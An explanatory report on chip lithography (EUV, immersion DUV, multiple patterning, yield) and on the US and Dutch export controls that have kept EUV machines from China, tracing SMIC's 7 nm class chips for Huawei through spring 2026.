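# Huawei's LogicFolding and US export controls on EUV lithography

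## How chips are printed and how export controls reach them

Leading chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on their chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes production EUV machines, and the United States and its allies have kept them out of China. In May 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei said that by 2031 it would match the transistor density of leading-edge chips without these machines, by stacking circuits in layers to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process. This raises the question of whether withholding the machines would still work if Huawei succeeds.

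### Printing a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The lowest layers hold the transistors, the tiny switches that compute, and the layers above hold the wires that connect them. A lithography machine works like a projector. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the usual arrangement, in which light shines through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and optics shrink the image and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Other machines develop the coating, etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit metal or insulator. The wafer then returns to the lithography machine for its next layer, which must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre).

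How fine the pattern can be depends on a short formula, which ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and a larger value gives finer features. k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the coating, the angle of the illumination and the corrections engineers build into the mask. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25.

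The best lithography that China can buy is immersion DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture, which reaches 1.35 on the best machines, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. The limit on feature size is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the aperture, or 35.7 nm. Actual machines get close to this limit, with a smallest feature of 38 nm according to ASML's *Light & lasers*.

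EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard machine has an aperture of 0.33. Dividing the wavelength by the aperture gives 40.9 nm, and a quarter of that is 10.2 nm. The practical figure is 13 nm, according to product text from ASML in eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*. EUV can print much finer features than immersion machines because its wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, which more than makes up for an aperture about four times smaller.

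Engineers usually talk about pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Pitch includes both the line and the gap, so it is twice the critical dimension.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Practical resolution | Finest pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 26 nm |
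| EUV, newest | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 16 nm |

Light of 13.5 nm is very hard to make and to handle. Almost every material absorbs it, so the machine has to work in a near vacuum and use mirrors instead of the lenses found in a DUV machine. Each mirror has more than 100 layers. No lamp or laser emits this light directly. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the machine fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial models, turning each droplet into a plasma that emits EUV light. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt, and volume production had to wait until 2018, when the company reached 250 watts. Carl Zeiss SMT supplies all the optics, and ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, warns that ASML would effectively be out of business without Zeiss.

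This concentration makes the technology controllable, because a government that can stop one company's shipments can deny the machine to a whole country. An EUV system is also hard to smuggle, since it weighs about 180 tonnes and, as Liu (2026) pointed out in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, needs extensive installation, calibration and service.

### Finer lines from older machines

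A pitch of 76 nm is much too coarse for a modern processor. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*, published by the international optics society SPIE, gives the tightest pitches for 7 nm and 5 nm generation chips as 18 to 28 nm for the fins (the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors) and 24 to 32 nm for the metal wiring. A chipmaker without EUV reaches these pitches by multiple patterning, building up a single layer in several passes.

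The most direct form is litho-etch-litho-etch. Engineers split the pattern between two masks, each holding every second line, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart to print. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. This halves the pitch if the second set lands exactly midway. If it lands slightly to one side, one gap is too narrow and the next too wide.

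Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) avoids much of this problem, because the thickness of a film sets the position of the lines and the machine's aim matters less. The steps are as follows:

1. The factory prints a set of temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch that immersion DUV can manage, say 76 nm.
2. It covers them with a thin, even film, then etches the film off the horizontal surfaces. A strip of film, called a spacer, remains on each side wall of each mandrel.
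3. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where there was one mandrel, so the pitch is 38 nm.
4. It uses these spacers as the mandrels for a second round, which brings the pitch down to 19 nm.
5. It cuts the lines. The film runs around the ends of the mandrels as well as along their sides, so the lines come out joined in loops, and Chen, in *SAQP cost reduction*, notes that wiring is useless until the factory has cut them. The cuts take extra exposures, with masks of their own.

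The lithography blogger chentfred, in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, also gives 19 nm as the finest pitch that immersion DUV can reach this way. That is finer than the 26 nm a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure, though EUV users can apply the same techniques from a finer starting point. So the lack of EUV does not in itself stop a Chinese factory from printing very fine lines, but it does make them expensive.

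Part of the expense comes from repeating steps. Each pass requires its own coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and inspection, and often another mask. A layer that needs three exposures also uses the lithography machine for about three times as long, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. The scheme that chentfred proposes for a layer of fine wiring would take three DUV masks, or four at worst. EUV removes many of these steps, as Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es argued in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. All three worked for ASML, which sells the machines, but the point follows from the formula.

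Alignment is a harder problem. At a pitch of 19 nm, each line and each gap is about 9.5 nm wide. A cut has to sever one line without damaging its neighbours. If even an ideally sized cut is off by 5 nm, it will either leave part of its own line intact or damage the next one. SAQP aligns the lines automatically, but not the cuts. Samirul Ariff Othman, an analyst quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), said immersion DUV's extra steps would probably cause alignment errors, defects and lower yields.

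Spacers also limit how engineers can lay out a circuit, because they come in pairs and run in parallel. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, filed a patent application in October 2024 that combines SAQP with litho-etch-litho-etch to give engineers more freedom. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred interprets this as choosing flexibility over density. A less dense layout needs a larger chip for the same circuit, and larger chips fail more often.

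### Why defects matter so much

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. The simplest model of it assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one kills a chip:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the chip (or die), D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, and e is about 2.718. Yield falls exponentially as A or D grows.

Suppose a factory has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 cm² then has a yield of 82%, and a large AI processor of 6 cm² has a yield of 30%. Now suppose that extra patterning passes raise the defect density to 0.5. The phone chip drops to 61%, which a company might well accept. The AI chip drops to 5%, so the factory throws away 19 of every 20 that it makes. (The figures are invented, but the shape of the result is not.)

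Real factories do somewhat better than the formula because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits to replace broken ones. Even so, the same process can be good enough for phone chips but produce too few working large AI chips to be economical. We can therefore infer little about what a chip cost to make from the fact that it works and is on sale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reported that multiple patterning had brought China close to the 5 nm class, but that experts thought the penalties in yield and die size made further progress this way unlikely to be worthwhile. Their objection applies to printing ever finer lines with DUV, whereas stacking layers is an attempt to increase density without finer lines.

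### Node names and density

"7 nm", "5 nm" and "1.4 nm" are names of process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. The number once corresponded to a physical feature of the transistor but no longer does. By SPIE's figures, the tightest pattern on a 7 nm or 5 nm chip repeats every 18 nm or more. Each manufacturer picks its own labels, so two processes with the same number can differ considerably. SMIC calls its recent processes N+2 and N+3, without a nanometre figure, so outsiders disagree about which nodes they are equivalent to.

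Transistor density is the better measure because it is based on a count of transistors. It is usually given in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), so a chip with 15 billion transistors on 100 mm² has a density of 150 MTr/mm². Measuring only the most tightly packed logic circuits gives a higher figure than dividing all the transistors on a finished chip by its total area, because the chip also has less dense regions, such as the circuits that connect it to the outside world. Densities from different companies can be compared only if they were measured the same way.

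Huawei's target is an equivalent density, which is the number of transistors in all the stacked layers divided by the area of one layer. If Huawei joins two 100 mm² layers of 150 MTr/mm² each, the equivalent density is 300 MTr/mm², although the lines on each layer are no finer than before. The resolution formula doesn't limit equivalent density, but the factory has to print 200 mm² of silicon to reach it, with all the passes and defects that involves.

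### Licences, lists and the long reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular customer. A licence requirement differs from a ban because its effect depends on how officials treat applications. The Government of the Netherlands said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it judges applications for DUV machines case by case, so its measure is not an export ban. A stricter policy is a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

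The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US export control system. It keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled items without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. On its own, the list would leave a gap, because Huawei could buy goods with no American parts from suppliers outside the United States.

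The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) closes much of that gap by extending US controls to certain goods made abroad using American technology. The rule has several versions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out two main ways an item can be covered. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as a chip designed with American know-how. Or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself a product of US technology. For example, a contract chipmaker in Taiwan that etches wafers on an American machine needs a US licence if it knows the chips are for Huawei, even if they never enter the United States.

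The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) confirms that the rule binds non-US companies and covers even unfinished wafers. It states that the presumption of denial applies to most license applications, with case-by-case review for telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the idea to chipmaking machines. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) allows US controls to apply to a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip made with American tools. BIS added that one can presume any chip was made with such tools. Since every modern lithography machine contains chips, the principle covers practically all of these machines.

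The Bureau of Industry and Security then generally exempted exporters in 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the new licence requirements. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists these countries. The agency reasoned that their governments can control the equipment themselves.

The Dutch government decides first whether ASML can export a machine. Its regulation, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, defines controlled equipment by technology or performance. Immersion DUV and EUV machines both need a Dutch export licence, which the government could formally grant for sales to China. However, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), a Reuters report in The Star, US pressure has kept the Dutch from ever letting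 ASML ship its best EUV tools to Chinese customers.

Washington can use law as well as diplomacy. ASML does some of its manufacturing in Wilton, Connecticut, and in San Diego, and US law can apply to a foreign machine because it contains American parts. Those parts must usually make up more than a set share of the machine's value, which is 25% for most goods bound for China. BIS set the threshold at zero for certain immersion DUV machines destined for advanced chip production, but it exempted exports from countries that have the same machine on their own control lists.

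In September 2024, the Dutch government added two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, to its export control list. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would then apply to the Dutch government rather than the US government for licences to export them.

US law also affects lithography machines that China already owns, because they need spare parts and engineers for as long as they run. ASML's *Strategic report* describes licence requirements for sending US-origin items to certain Chinese companies, and limits on the help that US persons may give to advanced factories in China, even with equipment that is not American. These rules matter to ASML because customers in China provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, even without EUV sales.

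## 2018 to 2024: how China was denied EUV machines

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, and the Dutch government at first licensed the export. The United States spent about a year urging the Netherlands to stop the sale. The Dutch government then declined to renew the licence, and the machine never shipped, although no law had changed.

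Over the same period, separate US measures stopped Huawei from buying foreign chips and from hiring foreign factories to make the chips it designed, but did not control who could buy lithography machines. Neither these measures nor the EUV restrictions covered immersion DUV machines, which ASML kept selling to Chinese factories for years afterwards.

### The EUV licence

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) is the fullest account of the lobbying, and relies mostly on unnamed people familiar with it. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see whether its American parts exceeded the 25% threshold for US control. One source said they did not.

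The remaining option was to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Lithography equipment comes under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member government makes its own licensing decisions. US officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and Defense Department officials met their counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. In public, Pompeo asked only that allies not "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", and did not mention chip equipment.

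ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China expired unused on 30 June 2019. On 18 July the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House, where a deputy national security adviser raised the sale with Dutch officials and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government would normally consider a renewal within eight weeks of expiry, but a public Dutch database showed no new licence in that time. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application and had not delivered the $150 million machine.

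Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The timing fits that conclusion, but the Dutch government would not discuss the case, so its reasons are not on record. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported that the ambassador confirmed later that month that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China.

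The denial of EUV machines to China began as a Dutch decision on one customer's licence, and it became general because the Dutch never approved another sale to China. A different Dutch government could in principle decide differently. Later accounts often get this history wrong. Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024), for example, says that US rules imposed in 2019 stopped the sale of EUV machines to China, but if Reuters' source was right about the audit, the US government had no such rule available.

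The decision applied only to EUV machines. ASML was still shipping earlier generations of equipment to China, so it expected its sales there to grow in 2020 with or without the EUV licence.

### Huawei loses its foreign chipmakers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, six weeks before the EUV licence expired. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including supplying Iran with American goods, technology and services without a licence, and alleges that the company obstructed investigators. These stated reasons had little to do with China's chip industry.

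The listing covered Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including its chip design arm, HiSilicon. Anyone sending them items subject to US export rules now needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default. This cut Huawei off from most American components and software. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced processors, could still supply it because chips made in Taiwan generally contained too little American material to fall under the rules.

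BIS tried to close that gap in May 2020 by changing the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The new rule covered foreign-made chips designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates if the maker used essential US-derived equipment and knew the chips were going to Huawei (Federal Register, 2020). A separate provision covered the designs themselves if HiSilicon made them with controlled design software. Factories could still ship chips already in production on 15 May if they did so before 14 September.

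The US rule worked because TSMC had no practical substitute for American tools. The company complied at once. In its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) in July, management said TSMC had accepted no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it any wafers after 14 September. When an analyst asked whether TSMC could build an advanced factory without American technology within five or ten years, chief executive C.C. Wei replied that progress would be extremely difficult without the best available equipment, and that TSMC was not attempting it.

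The Huawei measures and the denial of EUV came to reinforce each other. At the time of the call, TSMC was starting volume production at 5 nm, using EUV, and one analyst asked how it would fill those production lines without so important a customer. Until September 2020, Huawei did not need China to own an EUV machine, because it could pay TSMC to use one on its behalf, as most chip designers do. After that, it had to rely on Chinese factories, which had no EUV machines.

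Because the May rule depended on who had designed the chip, foreign companies could still sell chips of their own design to Huawei. *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the August revision as a response to loopholes of this kind.

That revision came on 17 August. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), the rule now covered any foreign-made item based on US software or technology if it would be part of, or used to make, something that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. It also covered such items whenever Huawei was a party to the deal, even as an intermediary. The purpose was to restrict foreign-made chips as much as comparable American ones. BIS named another 38 affiliates and let a temporary licence lapse, leaving a narrow exception for security research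 on existing networks. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei of having "worked through third parties to harness U.S. technology".

After August 2020 Huawei's suppliers could still apply for licences, and Huawei could also turn to SMIC. On paper the rule also covered chips SMIC made for Huawei, since it applies to transfers within a country and SMIC's factories contained American equipment. TSMC, which is in Taiwan, had told investors it would follow US regulations fully. But SMIC is in China, where the government had strong reasons to want Huawei supplied and US inspectors have little access.

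### SMIC and the 10 nm line

Four months later, on 18 December 2020, BIS also listed SMIC and ten related entities, making the quality of China's own chipmaking a target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian industry to support the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. Ross said in a statement from the US Department of Commerce (2020) that the aim was to keep China from using American technology "to enable indigenous advanced technology levels" that would support its military.

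SMIC's terms were much milder than Huawei's. Its suppliers needed a licence for every US-controlled item, but officials would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, which included EUV, and would judge everything else case by case.

A Commerce Department official called this a "forward-looking technology redline" on a call with reporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC was still making mostly older types of chip and would certainly need a US tool to reach production at 10 nm.

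The word "uniquely" weakened the rule because most chipmaking equipment can be used for more than one process node. An immersion DUV machine that prints 28 nm chips in single exposures can also print 7 nm chips with multiple patterning, and the etching and deposition machines used with it are similarly flexible. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that a machine had uses above 10 nm and avoid the presumption of denial.

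The law firm Dorsey & Whitney noted in *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) that SMIC could still import American technology for chips above 10 nm, and might already own much of what it needed to go below that. SMIC did later make 7 nm class chips without EUV. The listing also did not stop ASML from shipping immersion machines from the Netherlands.

### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

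In 2020 TSMC was starting volume production at 5 nm, so holding SMIC above 10 nm would have kept it at least two generations behind. This reflected a policy that National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan described, and rejected, in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had used a sliding scale under which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead", but that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

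When the aim was a gap of two generations, officials could allow the sale of older machines as long as the gap held, and could relax the rules as the frontier advanced. The new aim is the largest possible lead, so any sale that helps China make better advanced chips works against it. The new aim also sets no number, so it is hard to say when the policy has succeeded. If China were three generations behind, the old aim would be met, but an official could still argue for tighter rules under the new one.

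Sullivan also wanted export controls to do more than keep technology from adversaries. He cited the restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year as proof that controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield.

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rules that put the new policy into effect. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes their purpose more narrowly than Sullivan had, as restricting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, interprets the rules more broadly, connecting them to Sullivan's speech and calling the approach technology containment.

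The earlier measures had named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to China as a whole, in three main ways:

- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them.
- **Factories.** Exporters needed a licence for any US-controlled item that they knew was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For logic this meant 16 or 14 nm and below, using transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon. The rule set separate thresholds for memory.
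- **People.** US citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support such a factory, even if the equipment involved was not American.

Officials would presume denial for factories with Chinese owners and consider those of foreign companies case by case.

The factory rule dealt with the weakness in SMIC's listing, because it depended on what the factory made instead of what the machine was for. An American etching machine could go to a plant making 28 nm chips, but needed a licence to go to one making 14 nm chips. But the exporter has to know what the factory makes, and a company that owns both kinds of plant may later move a machine from one to the other.

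A larger gap was that a Dutch or Japanese company could still sell China a machine that fell outside US jurisdiction, as long as it kept American staff away from the work. Immersion DUV mattered most because no American company makes the machines. For other kinds of equipment, American companies lost orders that foreign competitors were free to take. Washington therefore needed the main competitors' governments to adopt similar rules.

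### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. They did not publish it, and each carried out its part under its own law. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from July 2023, and the Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September. Neither measure named China, but a licence requirement lets a government approve sales to Taiwan or South Korea and refuse them to China.

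The Dutch regulation mattered most for lithography. The better immersion machines all have about the same resolution, so the regulation distinguished them by overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. It required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which meant ASML's 2000i and later models. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning, so the Dutch government in effect controlled the machines best suited to making advanced chips without EUV.

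The requirement did not stop deliveries immediately because ASML already held licences for shipments up to the end of 2023, which is why Fortune dates the Dutch controls from January 2024. Chinese chipmakers could thus buy the best immersion machines for four and a half years after the EUV licence expired, and they kept the machines they bought.

The next two models down, the 1970i and 1980i, have a slightly coarser overlay but can also produce advanced chips. BIS extended US controls to them in October 2023, but only for machines going to Chinese factories making advanced chips. The Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024 and required a licence for every export outside the European Union, whatever the customer produced.

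Even then, Dutch officials could approve immersion DUV sales to China, and older kinds of DUV machine, which work without water, needed no licence. Companies could also still service machines already in China. According to Fortune, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands in April 2024 to make companies stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the controls. Unlike a ban on new sales, a ban on servicing would reduce the value of machines already in China. The idea returned in 2026 in the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress.

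### The package of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, BIS added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. It also put controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, and extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to foreign chipmaking machines.

In theory, that extension gave Washington the power over ASML that it had lacked in 2018, when the audit found too few American parts. BIS chose not to use that power, and its exemption for allied countries left their governments to license lithography machines as before. The new rule mainly affected equipment from places without the exemption, such as South Korea and Singapore.

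The exemption gives the Dutch government a reason to keep its controls strict, since BIS wrote the list of exempt countries and can change it. In January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" on export controls and that he expected the same from Trump. But he described the Netherlands and the United States as aligned on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

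### The rules in force in December 2026

Most of this structure was still standing at the end of 2026.

| Item | Who licenses it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines for China | Netherlands | No sale approved since the 2018 licence lapsed |
| Immersion DUV machines for China, 1970i and later | Netherlands | Licence needed, judged case by case |
| US-controlled items for advanced Chinese chip factories | United States | Licence needed, denial presumed if the owner is Chinese |
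| Foreign-made chips for Huawei, if made with US technology | United States | Licence needed, denial presumed in most cases |
| US-controlled items for unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | United States | No licence needed on grounds of ownership alone |

Immersion machines remained the main point of dispute. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV models to China as early as that autumn. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that Moolenaar asked the administration to curb such sales.

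The most recent US rule concerns AI chips and the companies that make them. It is meant to stop Chinese users from getting around the controls by renting computing power in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

A US interim final rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with Chinese parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also tightens an earlier rule for contract chipmakers. They must presume that an advanced logic chip ordered by an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and they now have fewer ways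 to show otherwise. This makes it harder for Huawei to have chips made at a foreign factory through a front company.

The last row of the table reflects a rule that BIS wrote and then put aside. A legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not covered by the Entity List unless BIS names it too, and a company can set up new subsidiaries faster than BIS can list them. BIS named 68 Huawei affiliates in May 2019, 46 more that August and another 38 in August 2020, or 152 in all, reasoning that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the controls.

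On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced this with a general test, the affiliates rule. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any non-US company in which listed parties held 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) presents the suspension as one side of a trade bargain. China, for its part, suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers depend on.

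The one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published that day, continued it through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Until then, an American supplier may sell to a Huawei or SMIC subsidiary that is not itself on the Entity List without an Entity List licence, if no listed company takes part in the deal and no other control applies to the goods.

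## 2020 to spring 2026: the chips China made without EUV

In December 2020, US officials tried to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below, largely by denying it EUV. TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. But TSMC was the best contract chipmaker in the world, and even Intel had struggled. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* calls Intel's 10 nm process disastrous and cites it as proof of how much multiple patterning can raise costs and reduce yield.

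Many in the industry also believed that nobody could mass-produce chips at 5 nm or below without EUV. SMIC has since proved the officials wrong about 10 nm, but by spring 2026 it had not reached the density of TSMC's 5 nm process.

### The Mate 60 Pro

SMIC's first 7 nm class chips were for mining cryptocurrency. It made them with a process it called N+1 and was selling them by July 2022, perhaps a year earlier. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory, so it was still unclear whether SMIC could make anything more complicated.

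On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor of Huawei's own design, the Kirin 9000s. Since losing access to TSMC in 2020, the company had been buying phone processors from the American firm Qualcomm, and US controls limited it to 4G versions.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, had a Mate 60 Pro in its laboratory within days. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made the chip. The spacing of the transistor gates, the fins and the lowest wires was finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in a 5 nm process, so the analysts concluded that this was a 7 nm chip from SMIC's second-generation process, N+2. Dan Hutcheson, the company's vice chair, said the chip showed how far China had come without EUV and would probably lead to even tighter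 restrictions.

The die measured 107 mm², only 2% more than the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process in 2020. SMIC's process was less dense than TSMC's and fit fewer transistors into the same area, so Huawei had to leave out some circuitry. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) noted that Huawei cut the part of the processor that runs AI programs from three cores to two when it moved to SMIC, probably to save space.

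SMIC had bought most of the equipment legally, because few machines met the "uniquely required" test in its Entity List terms. Industry sources told CSIS that the overlap between equipment for 14 nm and 7 nm chips sometimes exceeds 90%. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Some American companies did not need a licence because they built their machines in Singapore or Malaysia. The department became much stricter about SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021, but by then SMIC mainly lacked practice with the equipment it already had.

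SMIC had also been developing N+2 since at least early 2020. The Mate 60 Pro is therefore good evidence that the 2020 controls failed to stop SMIC at 10 nm, but weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules, because much of the work was already done by then. But those rules aimed to push Chinese chipmakers back to older technology, and SMIC had moved forward instead.

Huawei's recovery in phones was still modest. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019 and had forecast sales of 30 million for 2023. After the launch it raised that forecast to about 40 million, half of them with the new 7 nm chips.

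### The Kirin 9030

Huawei's next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, used N+2 again. The Kirin 9030 followed in the Mate 80 series in late 2025. Some outsiders guessed that SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, others on a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a further development of SMIC's 7 nm technology. N+3 was denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

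Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements in June 2026. For comparison, they took apart a budget phone chip, the MediaTek Helio G99, made on TSMC's N6 process. N6 also evolved from a 7 nm process, but TSMC could use EUV for it. The figures for N+2 are calculated from the percentage changes they reported.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (from one transistor gate to the next) | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
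| Cell height (the height of a row of logic) | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |

Ahmad and Wagner put the density of SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 MTr/mm², slightly above the 107.7 of TSMC's N6, but SMIC needed a much more complex process to achieve it. The lowest wires on N+3 are finer than the 38 nm that double patterning with immersion DUV can reach, and their shape suggests that SMIC used quadruple patterning. The same layer on N6 needs only double patterning. SMIC also saved space by putting the electrical contact for each gate directly on top of the transistor instead of beside it, which TSMC does not do on N6.

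Huawei had applied for patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune. A patent application does not show that a method works in a factory, or at what yield. The Kirin 9030 is better evidence because Huawei was selling it in phones, but the teardown does not link SMIC's process to Huawei's patents.

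The 32.5 nm pitch made headlines because it is tighter than the 36 nm on Intel's latest processors, but SMIC is still far behind Intel overall. The pitch is that of the lowest wires, which only make connections within small blocks of logic. Intel can space these wires more widely because it has moved the power supply to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front.

The gap with the leading companies is clearer in performance. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier, but its efficiency is much worse. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on integer tests than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, making it more than five times as efficient. Even the fast core of Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

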